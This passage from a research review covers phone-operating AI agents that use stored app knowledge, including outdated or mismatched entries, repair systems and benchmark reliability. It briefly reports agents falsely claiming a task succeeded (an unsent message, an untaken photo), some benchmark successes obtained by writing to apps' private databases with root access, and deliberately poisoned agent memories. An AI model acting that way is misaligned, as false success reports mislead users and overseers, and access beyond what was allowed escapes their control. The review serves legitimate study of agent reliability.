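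DeltaReplay may also help when a stored run covers only the beginning of a task. In a test with Chinese apps, 15 tasks were harder versions of tasks in memory. Qwen3.8-Flash completed none of them without memory and seven with DeltaReplay. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because this group included only tasks that the agents without memory had failed when the researchers built the store, and the agents might have completed some of them on a second attempt. Among 18 tasks with no closely related record, the number completed rose from one to three.

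These results depend on finding the right record. DeltaReplay looked up records using the benchmark's task labels, which wouldn't exist on a user's phone. A language model also judged whether runs succeeded, although it agreed with AndroidWorld's scripts in 91.5% of the runs where the researchers could compare the two.

### Text or screenshots?

The Operator in Mobile-Agent-RAG always receives both a written subtask and a screenshot. Roh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Remember*, tested whether that is the best format. In their October study, they retrieved one step from a past run and gave it to Qwen3.5-9B as text, as a screenshot or as both. Their system, SwitchMem, chooses text or a screenshot separately for each step.

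| Memory format | AITW, action score (%) | LearnGUI, action score (%) | MobileMiniWoB++, task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 41.9 | 23.5 | 58.7 |
| Text | 48.8 | 35.6 | 53.3 |
| Screenshot | 49.3 | 37.4 | 57.6 |
| Both | 47.1 | 26.9 | 60.9 |
| SwitchMem | 51.4 | 38.1 | 63.0 |

AITW and LearnGUI use recorded phone tasks, while the agent carries out the MobileMiniWoB++ tasks live. No fixed memory format was best on all three benchmarks. Combining text and screenshots did much worse than using either alone on LearnGUI, but it was the best fixed format on MobileMiniWoB++. On that benchmark, text alone and screenshots alone both did worse than no memory, though with screenshots the agent completed only one fewer task.

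Screenshots were more useful on crowded screens and later in a task. Their advantage was also larger for actions such as system navigation or reporting the task's status than for taps and swipes. SwitchMem learned to follow these patterns, but it beat the best fixed format by only 0.7 points on LearnGUI and two tasks on MobileMiniWoB++. It also needs access to the model's internal activations, so it can't work with models available only through an ordinary online service.

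In an earlier desktop experiment by Choi and colleagues, small crops worked better than full screenshots. When Roh and colleagues adapted that method to phones, it scored lower than full screenshots on all three benchmarks, including 28.4% against 37.4% on LearnGUI. The best format therefore seems to depend on the model and the setting as well as the step.

### Did the agents omit fewer steps?

None of these five studies counts omitted steps directly. Lee and colleagues and Hsiung and colleagues measure whether tasks and individual steps succeed. Bai and colleagues had a model label 150 of the agent's actions as correct, ineffective, harmful or unclear, which leaves out any step it skipped. In the recorded tests used by Roh and colleagues, an agent that declares a task finished when it should press Send is marked wrong on that step, just as it would be for tapping in the wrong place.

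The checklist in *Mobile-Agent-RAG* comes closest to measuring whether agents complete every step. The share of missed items fell from 41.7% to 24.3% with Gemini and from 27.7% to 20.4% with Claude. However, the agent may have missed an item because it tried and failed, rather than because it skipped a step. Some items also go beyond the request. In a task about promising start-ups, one item is to mention their industries, which the user didn't ask for.

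With Gemini, the agent took about 5.8 wrong actions per task without the stores and 1.9 with them, estimated by multiplying the average number of steps by the share of wrong actions. The number of correct actions stayed at about 17, so the stores seem mainly to have prevented operational errors.

With Claude, the number of correct actions rose from 15.7 to 17.3, while wrong actions barely changed (from 1.6 to 1.4), and the agent completed more of the checklist. This would be expected if the stored plans led the agent to carry out steps it would otherwise have omitted, although some of the extra actions may have been unnecessary. Confirming this would require recording whether the agent attempted each missed item, with and without the Manager's store.

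## What happens when the stored knowledge is wrong or out of date?

Outdated knowledge can be worse than none. *REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) tested a phone agent in new versions of nine Android apps. The agent succeeded in 47.7% of its runs with no stored knowledge, 37.6% with action sequences recorded in the previous versions, and about 93% with sequences recorded in the new versions. An accurate entry can also mislead the agent if the search returns it for the wrong task or the agent uses it on the wrong screen.

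### How a correct entry goes bad

Han and colleagues compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps to find out how often updates break stored routes. Only 44% of the tasks kept exactly the same route. For the rest, the new version added or removed steps, moved the entry point to a function, renamed controls or put a distraction along the route.

Apps also change between updates. Advertisements and promotions appear and disappear, and companies test different layouts on different groups of users. A route recorded on one phone may therefore be wrong on another phone with the same version of the app.

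Suppose an agent has a stored procedure for texting someone: open the conversation, type the message, tap Send, and report that the task is done. An update then adds a "Send to this number?" box with Cancel and Confirm buttons. If the agent follows the old procedure, it taps Send and reports success while the box is still open, and the message is never sent. The agent carried out every stored step, so the omission comes from the record. Without the record, it might well have noticed the box and pressed Confirm.

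A renamed button would do less harm than the confirmation box. A program that can't find the label "Send" has to stop, and the agent then looks at the screen again. The confirmation box doesn't stop the program, because all the old steps still work.

### How much harm an update does

In *REBASE*, an agent that replays recorded steps did worse with old recordings than with none in all nine apps tested. Each recorded step identifies its target by type, label and position in the UI tree. If the target is there, the program acts on it without consulting the model, which in these tests was Qwen3-VL-8B. Wu, Huang and Zhao ran the whole test three times, with five tasks per app and five attempts at each task.

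Much of the damage came from steps that still seemed to work. In 62.2% of runs, the agent still found something to act on when it followed a step that the update had broken, and it didn't detect the mismatch until three steps later. By then it may have had to back out of several screens.

The average loss was 8.4 percentage points when an update moved elements and 12.7 points when it added a dialog or a permission prompt. The ranking of update types is uncertain because the nine apps were divided among four types, leaving only a few per type, but it fits the example of the confirmation box.

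The overall loss of 10.1 points is for updates that affect the stored steps. For each app, the researchers chose the next release that changed a screen on a recorded route, and many updates don't change one. An agent that treats a record as advice may also lose fewer points, because it can depart from the record when the screen looks different.

### Teaching an agent to doubt its guidance

Han and colleagues assume that there will always be some wrong entries in the stored knowledge, and train their agent, SAGE, to judge each entry before acting on it. The model checks whether the guidance serves the user's goal, whether the steps taken so far match the beginning of the guidance, and whether the current screen offers the next suggested action. If all three checks pass, the model follows the guidance. If the guidance serves the goal but another check fails, the model uses only the parts it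 judges reliable. If the guidance doesn't serve the goal, the model ignores it. The model must write down this verdict before it chooses an action.

To create training data, the researchers took correct routes from their app maps and made five altered copies of each, based on the changes they had found between app versions. They trained the models to give the right verdict and action for every copy. They used ordinary fine-tuning to train the comparison models to choose actions from the request, the screen and the history, and gave them stored guidance only in the test.

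The table shows how each kind of guidance changed the step accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points, compared with the same model without guidance.

| Guidance | How it differs from the right route | Right verdict | Ordinary fine-tuning | SAGE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No difference | Follow | +13.06 | +20.41 |
| Reworded | Same steps in other words | Follow | +4.90 | +15.51 |
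| Extra steps | Irrelevant steps added | Partly follow | +3.67 | +11.84 |
| Missing steps | Some steps left out | Partly follow | −1.63 | +8.98 |
| Wrong ending | Right at first, then a wrong branch | Partly follow | −3.67 | +8.16 |
| Another goal | A route to something else | Ignore | −1.63 | +6.12 |

On a test of 245 recorded steps, correct guidance increased the number of correct actions by 32 with ordinary fine-tuning. Guidance with missing steps reduced it by four, and guidance with a wrong ending reduced it by nine. The harm from flawed guidance was therefore smaller than the gain that accurate guidance would have brought. Flawed guidance did less harm to other models. Qwen3-VL-4B, also with ordinary fine-tuning, improved with all six kinds of guidance.

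The verdicts account for only part of SAGE's advantage. Han and colleagues also trained a version that reasoned about the guidance but learned without verdicts. Averaged over the six kinds of guidance, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.45 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 9.59 with the reasoning and 11.84 with both reasoning and verdicts. Adding the verdicts slightly reduced this model's gain on two other collections of recorded tasks, but it raised the average gain across five models and all three collections from 5.59 to 7.87 points.

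The bottom row of the table is odd, since a route to the wrong goal shouldn't help. One possible reason is that these routes come from the same app's map, so they may share early steps with the right route. Another is that every SAGE training example included some guidance, so the model may have done unusually badly in the comparison runs without it. For the same reason, a larger gain over those runs doesn't prove that SAGE training produced the more accurate agent overall.

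The altered copies are artificial, so the researchers also tested the verdicts on hand-labelled real differences between app versions. Averaged over four models, the F1 score was 91.2% for guidance the agent should follow, 58.8% for guidance it should partly follow and 63.6% for guidance it should ignore. For "ignore", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's "ignore" verdicts that were right and the share of bad entries that it caught. If these two shares were equal, the models would have accepted, at least in part, more than a third of the entries they should have rejected.

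Guidance meant for a different goal also remained a problem when Han and colleagues trained a model on one collection of tasks and tested it on another. In one such test, the mismatched guidance lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 4.79 points with SAGE training and by 3.42 points with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Flawed guidance on a live phone

Han and colleagues then ran two small models on 144 live tasks from AndroidWorld, AndroidLab and MobileWorld, all in parts of the apps that their explorer had covered. The table shows the average change in task success, in percentage points, when the models received guidance.

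| Model and training | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | −6.80 | −10.32 | −6.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, SAGE training | −2.60 | +0.31 | +7.70 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | −7.66 | −1.52 | −2.34 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, SAGE training | −1.70 | +1.26 | +5.22 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, guidance lowered success on all three benchmarks. With SAGE training, guidance lowered success by less on AndroidWorld and raised it on the other two.

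Each of these figures is an average over all six kinds of guidance, most of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and they report no separate live result for correct guidance. The figures therefore don't show that accurate knowledge hurts a phone agent. Correct guidance could have helped a lot even where the average was −6.80. For example, the average would be the same if correct and reworded guidance each added 10 points and the other four kinds subtracted an average of 15.2.

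Even the guidance treated as correct may have been slightly wrong, because it came from exploring the apps. Each live task began from the benchmark's own starting state, which could differ from the states seen during exploration.

The results show that gains in step accuracy can disappear in live use. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on the recorded steps had risen by an average of 8.44 points across the same six kinds of guidance. One likely reason is that a mistake affects the next step only on a live phone.

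### Correct entries used at the wrong time

Stored knowledge can mislead an agent even when the app hasn't changed. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, an agent asked to find attractions near Berlin called a stored shortcut meant for finding hotels.

A shortcut can also fit the request but not the current screen. For example, Mobile-Agent-E began a stored Walmart search while it was still in the list of recent apps. *MemSecBench* (2026), which covers language-model agents in general, classes this as a failure of scope, where an agent applies a rule outside the setting in which it was right.

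Mobile-Agent-E also writes shortcuts for itself after each task, and Wang and colleagues found mistakes in some of them. One shortcut is supposed to switch to another app and search there. It opens the list of recent apps, taps where the search bar should be, types the text and presses Enter, but it never taps the chosen app to open it. Every later task that uses this shortcut will omit the same step. The shortcut's condition is that the search bar must be visible after the switch, which the agent can't check before it starts.

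Another of its shortcuts, for creating a note, stores the exact coordinates of the Add button, which an update could move.

One remedy is to search for entries by starting screen as well as by goal. Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, store short action sequences, each with a description of the screen it needs and the result it produces. The score for a stored entry is

score = sim(needed screen, stored screen) × sim(current goal, stored goal),

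where sim is the cosine similarity of the two descriptions. Suppose an agent in the list of recent apps wants to search for oranges. A stored Walmart search might match its goal at 0.95 and its starting screen at only 0.30. A search by goal alone would rate the entry at 0.95, while the product is 0.29, low enough to reject. (These numbers are invented.)

With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the agent completed 41.0% of AndroidWorld tasks without memory and 66.4% with the full system. When Mi and colleagues searched the memory by goal alone, success fell to 29.7%, below the result without memory. However, removing any one of the four parts they tested cut success to 40.1% or less. The parts evidently depend on one another, so matching the starting screen might help much less by itself.

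One of those parts deletes weak entries. It scores each entry by how often and how recently the agent has used it, then divides the score by 1 + γK, where K is the number of failures recorded for the entry and γ sets the size of the penalty. If γ is 1, three failures cut an entry's score to a quarter. Without deletion, the agent completed 39.2% of the tasks, about two fewer than with no memory. Mi and colleagues attribute this to obsolete entries. AndroidWorld uses fixed app versions, so these were presumably poor or superseded routes, not routes that an app update had broken. After a real update, the penalty would work only if the agent noticed the failures, and the *REBASE* results suggest that it often notices them late.

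It also matters whether the agent can reject every stored entry. Bai and colleagues tested this on 30 AndroidWorld tasks for which the store held only other tasks in the same app. Their agent completed 13 tasks without memory, 15 with memory when it could check each stored step against the screen and reject it, and 6 with memory but without those safeguards.

Relevant records can also lead a model to make errors. In the desktop tests by Choi and colleagues, the full screenshots that made GPT-5.4-mini's clicks less accurate also raised the share of tasks in which it missed hidden operations, such as commands inside menus, from 67.1% to 78.8%. An agent can therefore miss a step even when the stored run that the screenshots came from was correct.

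### Checking and repairing entries

A program can check a stored step before using it. *MobiAgent* (2025) describes a system that checks the place where a button was recorded and discards the stored action if the content there has changed. This would catch a moved or renamed button, but not the new confirmation box, because the Send button still looks the same.

Wu, Huang and Zhao therefore check the result as well. A recorded step passes only if

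[target found before the action] × [next screen matches the record] = 1,

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. In the texting example, the first bracket is 1. After the tap, the phone shows the confirmation box instead of the sent message, so the second should be 0, and the program stops before it reports success. The check isn't perfect, because two screens count as matching if at least half of their elements overlap. A small box that leaves most of the conversation in the UI tree could slip through.

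Because the second check also comes after the action, a broken step can run once on each phone before the program detects it. This is harmless if the step opens the wrong menu, but serious if it deletes a file or places an order.

When a step fails, the phone sends a description of what has changed around the missing element to a larger model in the cloud. The cloud model works out new steps, tests them on a virtual phone and sends them back for the agent to replay. If the first description isn't enough, the phone sends more, up to a full screenshot. The cloud can also replay copies of the recordings as soon as a new version of the app comes out, and prepare repairs before any user needs them.

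| What the agent did with its old recordings | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Used them unrepaired | 37.6 |
| Recorded a new route after a failure | 69.3 |
| Got written advice from the cloud instead of new steps | 80.4 |
| Got new steps from the cloud (*REBASE*) | 93.8 |

The full system did about as well as recordings made in the new version. Written advice was much less effective than steps the agent could replay, and the researchers conclude that a small model repeats an action more reliably than it interprets instructions. The part of the UI tree around the missing element was enough to fix 79.1% of the failing steps, and adding a screenshot raised this by only 9.4 percentage points.

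These repairs are easier for some apps than for others. The cloud could replay 86.7% of the recorded routes in the nine test apps, and the rest depended on a login, a payment or the state of the individual phone. The test apps all come from AndroidWorld, and every failure in them left a usable UI tree. Repairs would probably be harder for shopping and banking apps, because much of what they show depends on the user's account.

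*Coati* (2026) keeps a manual for each app that describes landmarks on its pages and ways to recover from mistakes. The manual also records the app version and language in which the agent observed them. Before each step, the agent retrieves a few relevant entries as advice, but the current screen always takes precedence. That rule would help with the confirmation box, provided the model recognises that the box needs an answer. New entries go into the manual only after the agent has completed a task and the revised manual has passed a check.

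Checks like these also matter because someone could alter a store on purpose. *MemForm* (2026), which also covers language-model agents in general, reviews research in which false entries in an agent's memory changed its later behaviour. *Coati* limits the effect of a bad entry by giving its safety rules precedence over anything in the manual, and it can protect parts of a manual from later changes. Removing a false entry may not be simple. *MemSecBench* lists cases in which a correction fails to take effect or a repair also deletes good information.

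## Is local knowledge still needed as models and other remedies improve?

Current models still benefit from stored knowledge, but mainly in apps they don't already know. *Coati* tested both familiar and unfamiliar apps with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent model. In the unfamiliar app, the required page was four menus deep. The agent needed a median of 18.5 steps to reach it without stored knowledge, and six or seven with a manual it had written on an earlier visit. In Google Messages, which the model already knew, it took about five steps either way.

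### What current agents can do

Most experiments on local knowledge used models from 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which Alibaba published in July, gives these success rates:

| Model | MobileWorld (%) | MobileWorld-Real (%) | AndroidDaily (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 82.1 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2 | 88.7 | 95.2 |
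| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1 | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5 | 84.7 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9 | 32.4 | 60.9 |

The first and last models were trained to operate interfaces, and the other four are general models. The MobileWorld column covers the 117 tasks that use only the screen. The other two benchmarks use real phones.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reports that the best score on MobileWorld's leaderboard was still 63.2% on 24 May. The paper's re-runs of some open agents came close to their leaderboard scores, with 43.2% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B (43.9% on the leaderboard) and 26.3% for MAI-UI-8B (27.5% on the leaderboard).

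A high score on an emulator doesn't guarantee one on a real phone. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports that its agent had a success rate of 82.6% on AndroidWorld and 42.0% on a separate test with physical phones.

### Why AndroidWorld scores differ so much

The top seven entries on AndroidWorld's leaderboard score between 97.4% and 100%, while researchers who re-run open agents often get about 70% or less. Much of this gap comes from comparing different agents. The top entries mostly use commercial models, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 3.7, whereas the original reported scores for the open agents GUI-Owl-1.5 and MAI-UI-8B were only about 70%.

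Some scores fall when other researchers repeat the test. In this table, the first re-run is from *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The second is from *Coati* for FinalRun and from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* for the others.

| Agent | Reported (%) | First re-run (%) | Second re-run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinalRun | 97.4 | 71.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9 | 54.3 | – |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7 | 51.7 | 68.1 |
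| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.4–69.8 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.3 | 50.9 | 57.8 |

FinalRun, which adds app knowledge to the M3A agent, dropped the most. Part of the drop may be due to the backbone model, since Lim and colleagues used Gemini Flash 3.0 and the original entry may have used a stronger model.

Coati's developers give two other reasons why FinalRun and similar agents scored lower in their test. First, they enforced AndroidWorld's official step limits, about ten steps for a simple task, while the other agents' released settings allow up to about 120. Most of those agents' failures were runs that hit the limit. Second, they required every agent to work through the screen, whereas some of the reported successes came from writing directly to an app's private database, which requires root access (full control of the phone's system).

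The test environment and the prompt also affect scores. Lim and colleagues ran GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking in two versions of the environment, and it scored 72.4% in one and 54.3% in the other. They also gave the commercial models a prompt written for Qwen3-VL, which may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.5% in their test, while *HyMobileAgent* lists Gemini 3.1 at 80.2%. Chance seems to have a smaller effect. When Lim and colleagues ran each of six agents four times under the same conditions, no agent's scores varied by more than 5.2 points.

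Coati averaged 86.5% under the official limits. An earlier version scored 72.4%, and its developers then fixed problems they had found on the same 116 tasks, so the 86.5% may be somewhat inflated.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In Lim and colleagues' tests, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 49.1% of AndroidWorld tasks on its own, 71.6% as part of FinalRun, and 81.9% as part of another agent, MobileRun.

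Lim and colleagues also tested recovery on phones, which GUI-RobustEval had tested only on desktop computers. In 312 cases, an agent took over just after another agent's first mistake. MobileRun completed 67.0% of these, compared with 79.8% when it did the same tasks from the beginning. FinalRun's completion rate fell from 68.3% to 39.1%, so its app knowledge didn't make it good at recovering from errors.

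### Can models learn the apps instead?

If a model learns how an app works during training, notes about that app become redundant. In *Mobile-Agent-RAG*, retrieval raised step accuracy by 16.0 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro but by only 1.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already more accurate. Alibaba has since trained Qwen-UI-Agent on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps, and the training covered some of the apps' less common functions.

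Manuals also seem to add little for well-known software. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes a test in which four models operated eight desktop applications through code, with and without the official documentation. With the documentation, success rose by 1.4 points for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. The models had probably seen much of the documentation in training.

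But developers can train a model only on apps they have access to. They can't cover a company's internal app, an app released last week or the contents of a user's own account. Even a strong model can struggle with unfamiliar apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29 points lower on AndroidWorld tasks when AnyAppBench recreated them in new apps.

*SecAgent* (2026) reports evidence for both views. Training an agent on other apps raised its task accuracy in Kuaishou, a video app, by 13.8%, so some knowledge carries over. Other gains came from operations specific to one app, such as opening the "nearby" tab in Baidu Maps, which the paper concludes an agent can't infer from general knowledge.

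The high scores on real phones don't settle the question, because they measure little of how agents handle private information. MobileWorld-Real avoids tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, since those conditions couldn't be restored reliably. Qwen-UI-Agent's training data excluded the test tasks, but the model had probably been trained in many of the 104 test apps.

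What a model learns in training can also go out of date. After an app update, someone can correct a stored note without retraining the model.

### Newer models with and without stored knowledge

*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested stored knowledge with three models from 2025. The agent uses AppCards, short descriptions of an app's functions, controls and common procedures. For example, the card for a gallery app lists a long press as the way to select a picture. The cards draw on documentation, source code and past runs.

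The agent looks for more information when an app surprises it. Before an action, the model predicts what the next screen will show, and afterwards it describes what appeared. Let P and Q be the word probabilities in the two descriptions, and M their average. The difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)],

which is 0 if the descriptions match and 1 if they have no words in common. If the model was certain of "menu" and afterwards splits its probability evenly between "menu" and "dialog", the result is 0.31. The program adds a term for words outside the model's most likely choices, then keeps a weighted total for each app. When the total passes a threshold, it searches for information about that app.

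The table shows how many of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and of its 19 hard ones, each model completed.

| Model | All tasks, no AppCards | All tasks, AppCards | Hard tasks, no AppCards | Hard tasks, AppCards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 (84.5%) | 103 (88.8%) | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 (65.5%) | 83 (71.6%) | 9 | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 71 (61.2%) | 70 (60.3%) | 10 | 6 |

GPT-5 gained fewer completed tasks with AppCards than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but it also had fewer failures to fix. Its failures fell by 28% (from 18 to 13), while Gemini's fell by 18% (from 40 to 33). Chance could explain GPT-5's gain, since an exact paired test gives p ≈ 0.06 even if GPT-5 still completed every task it had completed without AppCards.

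UI-KOBE's app maps show a similar pattern with 2026 models. When Chai and colleagues tested the maps on AndroidWorld, Qwen3.5-Plus gained slightly fewer points than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but its failures fell by 33%, compared with 29% for the smaller model. So a smaller gain in points doesn't necessarily mean a stronger model has less use for app knowledge. Step accuracy in *Mobile-Agent-RAG* is an exception, because the share of wrong actions fell by 62% with Gemini but only 19% with Claude.

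Stored knowledge can still make a recent model perform worse. *PhoneCLI* (2026) turns app maps into commands for an agent that uses Qwen3.7-Plus. Information from the maps helped the agent in some apps and hurt it in others. The agent can also replay a recorded route without interpreting each screen, but it has to check where it landed because the replay may end on the wrong screen without warning.

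Coati mainly improved speed in the unfamiliar app. The median time fell from 190 seconds to 77, and all nine runs that used a learned manual succeeded. After an update replaced two of the app's tabs, the agent still took only 6 steps with the old manual, instead of 13 to 15. The test covered a single route in an app built for it, so ordinary apps may benefit less.

### What the other remedies can and can't fix

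Alternatives to stored knowledge include better models, software that checks the agent's work, text commands that bypass the screen, and functions that apps offer to assistants.

| Remedy | Errors it can prevent or fix | Errors it leaves | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or specially trained model | Misread screens, missed taps, poor plans | Wrong guesses about unfamiliar apps | A view of the screen and permission to tap |
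| Checking software | Failed actions mistaken for successes, some early stopping | Errors that don't show on the screen | A view of the screen before and after each action |
| Text commands | Misread screens, missed taps | Wrong values, changes made in the wrong place | The Android Debug Bridge, often with root access |
| App-provided functions | Navigation errors and steps omitted inside the function | Wrong function or wrong details | Support from the app's developer and permission to call the function |
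| Local app knowledge | Wrong routes, misunderstood controls, some omitted steps | Missed taps, errors from outdated or mismatched entries | Accurate records, plus a way to operate the app |

Coati's completion check cut the share of false claims of success from 8.0% to 5.4%. But it accepted claims that the agent had taken a photo when the shutter hadn't responded, because the camera's viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. A stored note to check the gallery for the new picture could help catch this error.

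### Operating a phone with text commands

An agent that uses text commands doesn't have to find buttons. To delete a video, one such agent in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* listed the files, deleted the right one and listed them again, while a screen-based agent needed seven steps.

The researchers gave general coding agents access to Android through the debug bridge, without screenshots or UI trees. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks and 51.9% of MobileWorld's screen-only set. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the best screen agent they re-ran, completed 69.3% and 43.2%.

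The two agents also used very different models, so this doesn't show that commands work better than the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 itself scored 56.4% on the MobileWorld leaderboard when it used the screen, though with different software around it. Qwen-UI-Agent's 82.1% is far above either result.

Some tasks also cannot be done with text commands. The researchers found command-based solutions for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 101 of MobileWorld's 117. The others involve actions such as taking a photo, recording audio or reading a receipt in a picture.

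*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* also classifies failed runs by their main cause:

| Main failure | What the agent does | Screen agents (%) | Command agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the specification | Takes a valid action with the wrong value, place or result | 40.4 | 76.7 |
| Repeated steps | Repeats an action that changes nothing | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Premature termination | Declares the task finished without checking the result | 23.7 | 5.7 |
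| Mismatch between reasoning and action | Does something different from what it reasoned | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Weak verification | Checks the wrong evidence | 0.0 | 3.6 |

Over a quarter of the screen agents' failures came from repeating the same action until they ran out of steps. Commands largely avoid this problem and reduce premature termination, but they make it easier to change the wrong data. These are shares of failures, so the command agents' higher figure for disobeying the specification doesn't mean they made this error more often overall.

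Command agents need app knowledge too. In one run, GPT-5.3 Codex had to add three recipes to a cooking app. It wrote directly to the app's database but set some fields to null, where the app stores empty text, and the task failed. In another run with better database tools, the same model looked at the existing recipes first, copied their format and succeeded. A local knowledge base could store that format.

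*Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) has the agent make its own reusable tools. On ten tasks in the same cooking app, the agent averaged 6.3 successes and 19.9 steps using only the screen, 6.0 successes and 19.0 steps with written skills added, and 8.0 successes and 7.5 steps with its own tools. On 17 calendar tasks, success barely changed (15.3 with the screen alone and 15.7 with the tools), but steps fell from 8.4 to 2.2.

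Access is the main obstacle to using commands on an ordinary phone, because a normal app can't read other apps' private files or reach the servers behind them. The agents in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* could read those files because they worked on an emulator with root access. On MobileWorld, their tools could also reach the servers behind some of the apps.

### Functions that apps offer to assistants

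Android's AppFunctions lets an assistant call an app's functions directly. A developer might offer a function for sending a message, with the recipient and text as inputs. The assistant fills these in, and the app sends the message. The assistant never has to tap Send, but it can still choose the wrong Mike or supply the wrong café name.

App functions are available only if developers add them to their apps one by one. For other apps, the fallback is Gemini's screen control, which works only in selected apps. The closest test of the benefit is the shortcut experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The shortcuts raised most agents' success rates, but only some of them called app functions directly.

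Researchers are also preparing agents to use both the screen and apps' own tools. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) tests its agents on screen-only tasks and on tasks that involve those tools.

OpenAI may be planning something similar for ChatGPT. *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes unreleased code that would let ChatGPT make calls, read and send texts, control media and view the screen, with the user's permission. The media control would pause or resume what is already playing, but wouldn't open an app or choose new music. OpenAI may never release these features.

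Independent developers have fewer options. Google Play restricts apps that use Android's accessibility service to act autonomously, so Coati's developers distribute it as source code for users to install themselves. A local knowledge base can't remove this restriction, because the agent still needs a permitted way to read the screen and tap.
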